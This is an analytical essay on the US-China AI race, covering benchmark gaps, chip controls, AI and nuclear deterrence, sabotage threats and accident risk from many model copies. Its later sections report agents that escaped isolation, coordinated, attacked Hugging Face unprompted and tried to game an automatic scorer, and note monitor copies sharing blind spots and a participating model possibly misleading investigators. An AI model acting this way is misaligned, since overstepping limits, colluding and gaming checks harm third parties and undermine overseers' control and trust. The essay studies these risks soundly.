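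The choice of test makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that downloadable models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, quoted in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, says Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. A model can learn from public questions that end up in its training data. Private tests are therefore a better guide to how it would handle unpublished tasks, which include most of what an army or an intelligence agency would want from it.

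Gaps also vary by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best downloadable model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that slightly older downloadable models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

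scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that even on the same test, a gap can mean two things: how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score. If the leader has just made a large jump, the first number may be three months and the second a year. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the model Raschka places three months behind scores 47 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A state worried about what its rival can do today learns more from the difference in scores than from the 93 days.

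Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated such measurements to the point where the gap reaches zero, and forecast a frontier-level downloadable model for 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best downloadable model three months behind. Epoch AI's average gap between downloadable and closed models was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Followers have kept pace with the leaders but haven't caught up, as one would expect if much of their progress comes from building on the leaders' work.

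### Could controls secure one or two years?

In May 2026, Anthropic argued that if the United States and its allies acted quickly, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, much longer than seven months. China could then have to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories release in 2028.

Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have the talent to compete but not the chips, and that they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If governments closed those routes, the shortage of compute would hold China back more, and the leader's advantage would compound, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods. AI that helps with research would strengthen this effect. Chip controls might also hinder distillation, which takes some compute to do well.

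The 3.25-month rule supports the lower end of this range. Without distillation, a ratio of 16 to 1 gives a lead of 13 months, and a 24-month lead would take a ratio of about 167 to 1. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and expects American chips to provide two-thirds of China's compute by the end of 2027. If China lost all of those chips and the ratio rose to 50 to 1, the lead would be about 18 months. Reaching 24 months would also require something else, such as a persistent American advantage in methods.

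Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly thought in March 2025 that even very strict chip export controls could not realistically keep the United States more than "a year or two" ahead (reported in Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's goal is therefore roughly the longest lead Allen considered realistic.

Enforcement has a mixed record. American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but left those companies free to rent the same chips in other countries. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Washington has since tightened the rules on renting. Tom's Hardware reports an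 estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as chips become harder to get and distillation becomes harder to do, which would be closer to Anthropic's goal but still short of it.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls on chips are less able to limit a single training run than a whole industry. A government can collect enough chips to train one excellent model but have too few to run it widely. Its models might trail its rivals' by only a few months, while its armed forces and companies have far fewer copies to use than their rivals do.

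Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since it competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Some Chinese executives nevertheless agree that copying has limits, but they draw the opposite lesson for policy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report in which he says that distillation can at best keep closing the gap, and that surpassing the leader this way would be difficult. If he is right, cutting off distillation would set China back for a while and then leave it with laboratories that no longer need American models. The United States would face a rival perhaps a year behind instead of six months, but one that might eventually overtake it.

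### Inventing AI and using it

All these estimates measure when a country has a model, not when the country benefits from it. Anthropic concedes that if China adopted nearly-frontier AI faster and more widely, the benefits could outweigh the disadvantage of having inferior models. China's government is trying to do this through its AI Plus programme, which aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Allen also called global adoption the "far more relevant figure" for judging where the United States stands.

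The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from earlier industrial revolutions that spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy matters more than inventing it. Before the First World War, Germany led in advanced industries such as chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the United States spreading new methods of making and using machines more widely. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

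The argument is easy to put in months:

head start in use = lead + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Suppose the United States has a model seven months before China, but American hospitals need 24 months to adopt it and Chinese hospitals need 15. Chinese hospitals will be using it two months before American ones. Shortening adoption by a month has the same effect as getting the model a month earlier, and when a technology takes years to spread, governments may find it much easier to shorten adoption than to extend their lead.

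It is unclear whether China really adopts AI faster. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that many accounts of China's strengths in AI describe official ambitions as if they were achievements. She also thinks China's large supplies of electricity and data do little to make up for its shortage of chips. The number of copies a country can run also limits adoption, so a large advantage in compute should help the United States use AI as well as invent it.

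### What a few months are worth

A lead is worth most when its holder can use the better model immediately, and software attacks are the clearest example. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds software flaws and combines them into attacks. An attacker with several months of exclusive access could have broken into thousands of networks, and might have kept its access to them after defenders obtained similar models.

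A defender has to repair its software before the same lead runs out. Six months after Mozilla's big round of Firefox fixes in April 2026, the downloadable GLM 5.3 could attack the browser in Epoch AI's test. Owners of software that received no such attention were no better protected than they had been six months earlier. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with Western cybersecurity agencies that it is no longer possible to keep powerful offensive capabilities from malicious actors. If so, a lead of this size gives defenders time to repair software, but doesn't let a state prevent others from getting the capability.

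A lead of a few months in AI may give no advantage when using the AI requires physical equipment that takes longer to build. Suppose two states each need three years to build a drone fleet, and both start now. One already has the best model for controlling the drones, and the other will have it in seven months. Both fleets will be ready at the same time with equally good software, because the second state can build its drones while it waits for the model. The lead would matter only if the better model also helped the first state build faster, or if its fleet already existed and needed only a software update.

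A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret when the speed of progress changes. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before. At that pace, a leader seven months ahead is as far ahead in ability as one with a 13-month lead used to be. The follower might also speed up, since it can copy better answers from each new American model and use that model as a better research assistant. If both improved twice as fast and the compute ratio stayed the same, then under the rule a 13-month lead would shrink to 6.5 months, though the difference in ability would be the same. A government would then have half as long to fix its software before rivals could attack it.

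Qian reports that none of the people she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. The policies she reviewed implied that a larger lead was always better. A defender could do better by comparing its lead with the time its own repairs take. If power station operators need 18 months to install a fix, a seven-month lead is too short. Quadrupling the country's compute to extend that lead to ten months would help them less than cutting the installation time to six months.

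## Whether a large AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

The argument that more AI has no strategic value assumes that no AI lead, however large, would let a state disarm a rival. A nuclear-armed rival that can still retaliate probably won't give up its territory or its government, however much AI the other state has. "More AI" here means better models than the rival's and the satellites, drones and interceptors those models help design and build.

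### Two conditions for a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough "to achieve complete world domination". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use the narrower idea of a decisive military advantage and say superintelligence would provide one only if it met two conditions. It would have to bring an extremely rapid or sudden leap in military capability, because other states could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. It would also have to undermine existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

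Katzke and Futerman grant both conditions, for the sake of argument, to people who want the United States to race, such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and ask what rivals would do if they believed the same thing. They answer that rivals might attack before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

Both conditions depend on the size of the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that, on a hypothetical scale of AI capability, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A small lead might therefore not be enough, and a rival could close much of a larger one by stealing the leader's weights. A leader that tried to widen the gap through very fast AI self-improvement could also lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage.

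Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that there are three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons before launch, disable the systems that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. It could also combine these methods, so that each only has to stop what the others missed.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

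Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Winter-Levy writes that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Govind Pimpale, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that satellites measuring depth with lasers could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Satellites would reveal positions only now and then, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine.

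Because the search area is so large, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a system checks 10 million patches of ocean and wrongly reports a submarine in one patch out of 100,000, each sweep produces 100 false alarms, while the rival may have only five submarines at sea. A better model that made a tenth as many mistakes would produce ten false alarms, which drones might be able to check. More copies of the old model would analyse the data faster but make the same mistakes.

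The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same time. In the earlier example, an attacker that could find each of five submarines half the time had a 3 percent chance of finding them all. If better AI raised the chance for each submarine to 90 percent, the chance of finding all five would rise to 59 percent, and at 99 percent it would be 95 percent. A rival could respond by keeping ten submarines at sea. With a 90 percent chance of finding each one, the attacker would then have a 35 percent chance of finding them all. One missed submarine would be enough to ruin the attack, since a single boat can carry as many as 200 warheads.

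The equipment may be harder to provide than the AI. Underwater drones run out of power quickly and can't communicate far without giving themselves away. Full coverage might take millions of sensors, including some in waters where the rival could sabotage them. The rival can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the sensors. The Modern War Institute expects AI to help with such deception, for example by letting drones adjust their signatures to imitate a submarine. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will remain reliable for 20 years or more.

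Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, and AI is better suited to finding these. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and a model could learn to recognise the trucks from photographs of military parades. An attacker that knows roughly where a truck is can destroy it by bombarding the whole area.

The area a strike must cover depends on how far the truck can drive before a warhead arrives. A truck that can go in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour, or 28 square kilometres after three minutes. AI can shorten the time needed to recognise a truck in an image, but not the flight time of a missile. Unless the missile can receive new directions on the way, a half-hour flight leaves the larger area to cover even if the AI works instantly. Trucks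 often have to stay on roads, which makes the area smaller.

The defender can also enlarge the area cheaply. A truck that goes twice as fast can reach four times the area in the same time. Nine convincing decoys for every real launcher would multiply the number of targets by ten, and netting over roads would hide them all from some kinds of satellites. The defender doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's to do any of this. But faster driving causes more accidents, which are more dangerous when the truck carries a nuclear missile.

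### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker that couldn't find the rival's weapons might still prevent anyone from ordering their use. More copies and better models could help directly by searching for flaws in the software that detects attacks and transmits orders. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to affect command systems, and also the hardest part of the problem to assess. Nobody outside a few governments knows what flaws those networks have.

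Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear weapons themselves are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. An attacker would have to target the systems around them. Lalwani says the American command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, while the Modern War Institute cites an estimate of more than 250. Many of these systems do the same job in different ways. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit even if AI helped the attacker locate them.

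An attacker would probably also need lasting access to the rival's networks. If the rival discovered that access, it might think a nuclear attack was starting. The attacker could not test its software on the real system. It would have to test it on a model built from what its spies had learned, so the test would be only as reliable as that information.

Even a completely successful attack on a country's leaders and command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister. The commander opens it if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, to bring about retaliation if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it. In 2022 North Korea said that if an attack endangered its command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically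 and immediately".

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that assumes very fast AI progress, predicts that an attack on command systems would delay retaliation by minutes or hours. Even that delay could help an attacker by giving it more time to hunt for the remaining submarines and launchers. The Foundation for American Innovation article similarly says it is unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright, but that AI could help confuse or delay one.

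States that feared such an attack could let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or build automatic launch systems. Goldstein and Salib suggest one that fires unless someone keeps sending it a coded instruction not to. They call these measures extraordinarily dangerous because of the added risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. But the measures would cost far less than a new fleet of submarines, and a government that expected to lose its deterrent might accept the risk.

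### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence could protect an attacker whose first strike missed some of the enemy's warheads, but it would have to be nearly perfect to stop them all. Suppose 100 warheads are launched and the defence has the same, independent chance of stopping each one. If that chance is 95 percent, at least one warhead will almost always get through. At 99 percent, the defence stops all of them 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and at 99.9 percent, it does so 90 percent of the time.

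The United States has 44 interceptors to protect its territory from long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the longer version of his article. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would stop all of them about 63 percent of the time. The table shows how many interceptors of the same quality it would need against 100 warheads.

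| Interceptors per warhead | Total interceptors | Warheads expected to get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 9 | practically zero |
| 6 | 600 | 0.8 | 43% |
| 9 | 900 | 0.08 | 93% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 0.007 | 99% |

As with warheads aimed at silos, the first 300 interceptors limit the damage but do almost nothing for a government that wants to escape retaliation altogether. That government gets nearly all the value between 300 and 900 interceptors, and gains hardly anything after 1,200. Against a fixed arsenal, the value of missile defence therefore does level off, but only after rising steeply.

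A first strike would make retaliation easier to stop. Suppose the rival has 600 warheads and the defence stops each with probability 0.99. The chance of stopping all 600 is about 0.2 percent. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, only 30 would be left, and the chance of stopping them all would be 74 percent. But surviving warheads tend to come in groups. If the strike destroyed everything except one submarine carrying 200 warheads, the chance would be 13 percent.

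Interceptors can share errors, just as missiles and copies of one model can. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival's decoys fool the software in every interceptor, adding interceptors cannot raise the chance of stopping every warhead above 95 percent. Better AI might recognise the decoys. But Winter-Levy notes that it would need data on what they look like to sensors, and that rivals could corrupt this data by behaving misleadingly in missile tests they expect others to watch.

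An attacker would also want to know how reliable its defence was before depending on it. To be 95 percent confident that the defence stops at least 99 percent of warheads, a state would need about 300 realistic tests in a row without a failure. For 99.9 percent, it would need about 3,000. Simulations are cheaper, and AI could run any number of them, but they would all rely on the same assumptions about the rival's weapons.

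Interceptors in orbit could hit a rocket while its engine is still burning, before it releases any decoys. But most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many times that number for a modern missile that climbs faster. Pimpale thinks a first strike would require roughly 100,000 interceptors. If the number needed grew in proportion to the number of missiles launched together from one area, that many could stop about 60 Hwasong-18s. His proposal therefore depends on better interceptors or on a first strike that leaves few missiles to stop.

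A rival can also retaliate without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government might try to smuggle a bomb into a port. Goldstein and Salib mention that a government could even threaten to detonate a large hidden stockpile at home, which no interceptor could stop and which would ruin the climate for everyone.

### Whether AI could make it affordable

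Pimpale argues in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation that high cost has protected deterrence more than physics has. The article compares how much each side must spend to cancel out what the other adds. In its example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the state building missiles wins. If AI did most of the engineering and interceptors cost $100,000, the state building interceptors would win.

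The result changes if interceptors sometimes miss. At nine interceptors per warhead, as in the table, stopping 100 single-warhead missiles takes 900 interceptors. These would cost $9 billion at the old price and $90 million at the new one, compared with $100 million for the missiles. At the new price, the state building interceptors would still spend slightly less than the state building missiles. But if each missile also released nine decoys that the interceptors couldn't distinguish from the warhead, the interceptors would cost $900 million.

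The example also assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but the article forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. With a tenfold fall, each interceptor would cost $1 million, and the 900 interceptors would cost nine times as much as the missiles. Pimpale writes of "orders of magnitude" in his longer version, so he may expect a larger fall.

The article uses the spending of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, as evidence. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and management, sales and legal work for another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made all of this free, costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of their present level. To make the products ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. That may be possible, since some production costs also come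 from engineering. A star tracker, an instrument that satellites use to find their orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a company can't remove the cost of metal, fuel and test sites by running more copies of an AI.

The article assumes that engineering costs fall for the leader but not for the rival. If the rival had similar AI, its engineering would get cheaper too, and the two states would go back to comparing the price of an interceptor with the price of a decoy. The argument therefore depends on a gap in AI and on how long that gap lasts.

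### Whether the rival can respond in time

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to build the necessary systems after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The American lead over China is about seven months. If the lead stayed the same, China would have models as good as the ones that started the project about seven months into construction, with at least 17 months of work remaining. Pimpale expects the gap to grow, because governments will keep AI research more secret and better AI will help the leader improve its models faster.

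Winter-Levy compares how quickly the leader can turn AI progress into a military advantage with how quickly its rival can adapt. Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build its satellites and interceptors. The rival notices after 12 months and needs another 18 to disperse its launchers and build decoys, so it is ready in month 30. If AI cut the leader's construction time to 18 months but the rival still took 30, the leader would have a year in which to attack. Very fast AI progress makes such windows more likely, though armed forces would still need time to absorb the new equipment.

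The rival may also not notice the leader's advantage. It would see thousands of satellites going into orbit, but it couldn't see an intelligence agency getting better at reading images the agency already had. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive dust. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival had built a superintelligence. Because such an advantage could be invisible, a state has good reason to move its launchers more often even before it has evidence of a threat. The leader couldn't easily tell whether the rival had secretly responded, so the advantage would be a poor basis for a first strike.

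*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, because China's own AI industry would let it develop new countermeasures. Russia has many more warheads than China but hardly any AI industry, so its arsenal would give it more time to develop countermeasures, but it would be poorly equipped to do so. The essay predicts that smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure, because they have fewer weapons and depend more on other countries.

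The essay also makes an economic argument about Russia. It predicts that a country without advanced AI would become so poor relative to the leader that it might collapse as the Soviet Union did. The Soviet Union did fall apart with its nuclear forces intact, so an arsenal doesn't protect a state from every kind of failure. But North Korea, Winter-Levy's example, better shows what an outside power can force a nuclear state to do. The United States and South Korea together have an economic advantage of about a thousand to one over North Korea, yet they have little power to make its government give up things it cares about.

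Even a state that could disarm a rival might not do it. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's claim to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon enough to launch hundreds of warheads. The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Pimpale's article replies that accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant. It adds that a state could win concessions without attacking if others widely believed it had this ability. But fewer deaths in the target country wouldn't reassure a president worried about one missed submarine, and a threat is harder to believe if carrying it out would be so risky.

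The optimists have the stronger argument about a contest between the United States and China. The leader has to find the rival's weapons, destroy them and stop any that survive, while the rival can foil the plan by succeeding at any one of several cheaper tasks. But this argument assumes that the rival stays alert and adapts in time. It is weaker for a small nuclear power with few launchers and no AI industry, and for any rival if progress becomes much faster.

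Mutual deterrence would also allow smaller wars, which better AI could help to win. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans had too little at stake to risk a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib conclude that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its ability to use force elsewhere.

### Sabotage as a limit

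A state that fears losing its deterrent can attack its rival's AI project before the rival is able to launch a disarming strike. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The state would begin by spying on its rival's laboratories and might then secretly spoil a training run, for example by getting an insider to alter the data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power or cooling, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles. As a further escalation, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

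They think this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders or sabotage the site during construction.

If the threat works, other states impose a sufficiency point on AI. A government can keep adding AI until its project begins to look like a bid for domination. Adding more after that makes an attack more likely, so it can reduce the government's security even if the extra AI would have been useful in other ways.

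Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this balance to last on its own. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of AI project, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. Finally, they want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences to preserve mutual deterrence.

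Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as its rival: China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence, China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and the United States backs down. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, for a combined probability of about 25 percent. These are personal estimates, and raising each to 80 percent would raise the combined probability to 51 percent.

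Deterring an AI leader is difficult partly because a training run has no obvious point at which it becomes intolerable. The leader could expand its projects a little at a time and never give its rival a clear moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter, as NATO's do when Russian aircraft approach its airspace. A rival could also start with small acts of sabotage to show it was serious. Gradual escalation works better against slow progress than against a sudden breakthrough, which might leave no time to move from small attacks to large ones.

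The other difficulty is nuclear deterrence. If China trusts its arsenal to survive American superintelligence, it has much less reason to risk a war over data centres. If it doesn't, it has a reason to attack to preserve its ability to retaliate, but a missile strike on American soil would risk American nuclear retaliation. Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, and governments already use them against each other, so they seem the most believable threat. They may also be enough to matter, since a six-month delay would remove most of a seven-month lead.

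The leader could respond by spreading its training over many sites or moving it underground, which would make sabotage harder but also delay the leader. A rival could also claim to have planted a hidden flaw in the leader's models. The leader would then have to rule out the flaw before trusting the models with a military operation. MAIM therefore looks more likely to slow a bid for domination than to firmly limit how much AI a state can build.

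### The suicide region

Fear of losing can also push states to build AI that they would rather nobody built. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows this with a model in which two states race to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do any mental task that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, and the other state gets a share S of that value. Otherwise the AI causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D.

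leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect whether a state prefers leading to following. Suppose V is 100, I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and the loser gets nothing. The leader can expect to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each state would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D doubles, the expected losses rise to 330 and 400, and leading is still better by 70.

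In this example, leading beats following whenever V is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens it, because doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 but doesn't change the lower one. The pressure to lead is even greater if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts the rival's chance of success at 0.75, its advantage from leading rises from 70 to 120.

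The comparison assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. Tan discusses earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint can be stable if the catastrophe would be terrible enough. Tan's own model starts after the race has begun.

It also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting means survival and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, he writes, there is "no credible threat of a second strike". He supports this claim with general statements about what superintelligence could do, but doesn't examine how it would find submarines or stop missiles. The assumption of complete dominance is doubtful for a race between the United States and China.

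If the loser keeps its nuclear forces, the leader gains less from winning. Suppose that 90 of the 100 units of value come from dominating the rival. Without domination, the leader can expect only 0.8 × 10, or 8, from deploying, which is less than the cost of 10. Leading is then no better than following, and the pressure to deploy disappears. But if domination accounts for only half of the value, the leader still does better than the follower by 30, so nuclear weapons would make the race less attractive without ending it.

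A loser that survives may also share in the economic benefits of AGI. If its share of V is 30 percent, the suicide region in the original example is still large, running from about 31 to 375. The region disappears only when the share reaches 49 percent. For this reason, Tan proposes a treaty to divide the gains, but the ability to retaliate wouldn't by itself get a state nearly half of those gains.

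Threatening to punish deployment itself, with sabotage or weapons, would add an expected loss for the leader alone, so it wouldn't cancel out. With the original numbers, the expected punishment would have to exceed 70, the advantage from leading, so a 15 percent chance of losing 500 would be enough. But the threat has to be believable, and a war in which the leader lost 500 would probably do the follower great harm too. Nuclear retaliation is easy to believe in after an invasion, but much harder to believe in after a rival has only deployed an AI.

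## Whether more AI makes its owner safer

In Tan's model, a state risks causing a catastrophe only once, when it deploys its AI. But a state that runs millions of copies takes a small risk with every task it gives them, whether or not it has a rival. If each run has a probability q of serious failure and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one serious failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula that gave the chance of solving a problem in repeated attempts.

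| Runs | Chance of a failure if q is one in a million | Chance if q is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | practically certain | 10% |
| 100 million | practically certain | 63% |

Making each run 100 times as reliable lets the owner do 100 times as many runs at the same risk. If the number of runs grows as fast as the world's AI compute, about 3.3-fold a year, reliability has to improve 3.3-fold a year to keep the risk constant. If each of the 50 million AI workers in Amodei's imagined country did one task a day, and one task in a million failed seriously, there would be about 50 serious failures a day.

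It is hard to show that q is that low. For 95 percent confidence, an owner would need about three million realistic tests in a row without a failure. Cheap copies let the owner run that many tests, but the tests won't reveal a failure that occurs only in conditions nobody thought to test.

Accidents also weaken the case for adding free copies as long as each does some good. Suppose each doubling of an agency's copies adds $100 million a year in value, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a $1 billion accident, for an expected damage of $1,000 a year. Doubling from 50,000 copies to 100,000 adds $50 million a year in expected damage, half the added value, but doubling from 200,000 to 400,000 adds $200 million, twice the added value. The agency does best with about 144,000 copies, even though another would cost nothing and still do useful work.

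### When copies fail together

Copies of one model share its flaws, so their failures may not be independent. Suppose a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each day. If they fail independently, at least one will fail on 63 percent of days, but more than five will fail on the same day only about once in five years. If a shared flaw makes either all of them fail or none, failures will occur on average about once in 2,700 years, but each will involve all million copies.

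The average is one failure a day whether copies fail independently or all at once from a shared flaw. Independent failures are easier to manage because the owner learns from small accidents and can prepare for the next one. With a shared flaw, the owner gets no warning, and defenders who could contain five misbehaving copies might have no chance against a million. However, an owner who discovers a flaw in identical copies can correct it in all of them at once.

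Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, studied similar problems in nuclear forces. His 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* describes how, one night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing a fence because he took it for an intruder. His alarm set off others in the region. The one at a Wisconsin airfield was miswired, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed interceptors before an officer stopped them. Sagan argued that safety devices can cause accidents because they add connections that nobody fully understands.

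Scott Sagan's 2004 article "The Problem of Redundancy Problem" gives three reasons why more guards might not make nuclear facilities safer. The same cause can disable the main system and its backup, people take less care when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and owners who feel protected take bigger risks. These reasons also apply to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. If three monitors each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions independently, only 0.1 percent get past all three, but if the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the full 10 percent get past them.

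Copies also have more chances to go wrong than warheads do, because a copy is useful only while it is doing something, whereas a warhead spends nearly all its life in storage. Copies can also influence each other.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could attack software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had asked them to. Their recorded reasoning suggests the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how an automatic scorer would grade their work, so that they could cheat.

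Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the investigators, published the same report. According to the report, about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main phase of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. If the agents had gone wrong independently, one agent's decision to attack would not have affected the others' decisions.

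The agents' shared weights are only one possible explanation. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in some situations. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way, which gave many agents the same reason to cheat. Most of the remaining attackers ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one set of weights.

Having many copies made the group more capable. The investigators believe it achieved things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This kind of teamwork would make a large workforce of copies more valuable, but here it served a goal OpenAI didn't want.

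The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far more material than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They couldn't rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry and could remove confidential details. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards, so a public product might have behaved better. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

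Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats the attack as a warning to the whole industry. The economic damage was small, but he thinks a swarm with greater abilities and similar motives could have been catastrophic. He worries that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over computers across the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast. The forecast depends mainly on better models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already organised in large numbers.

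He proposes slowing the improvement of models until safety work can catch up. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement that included China. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

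### When defence looks like preparation for attack

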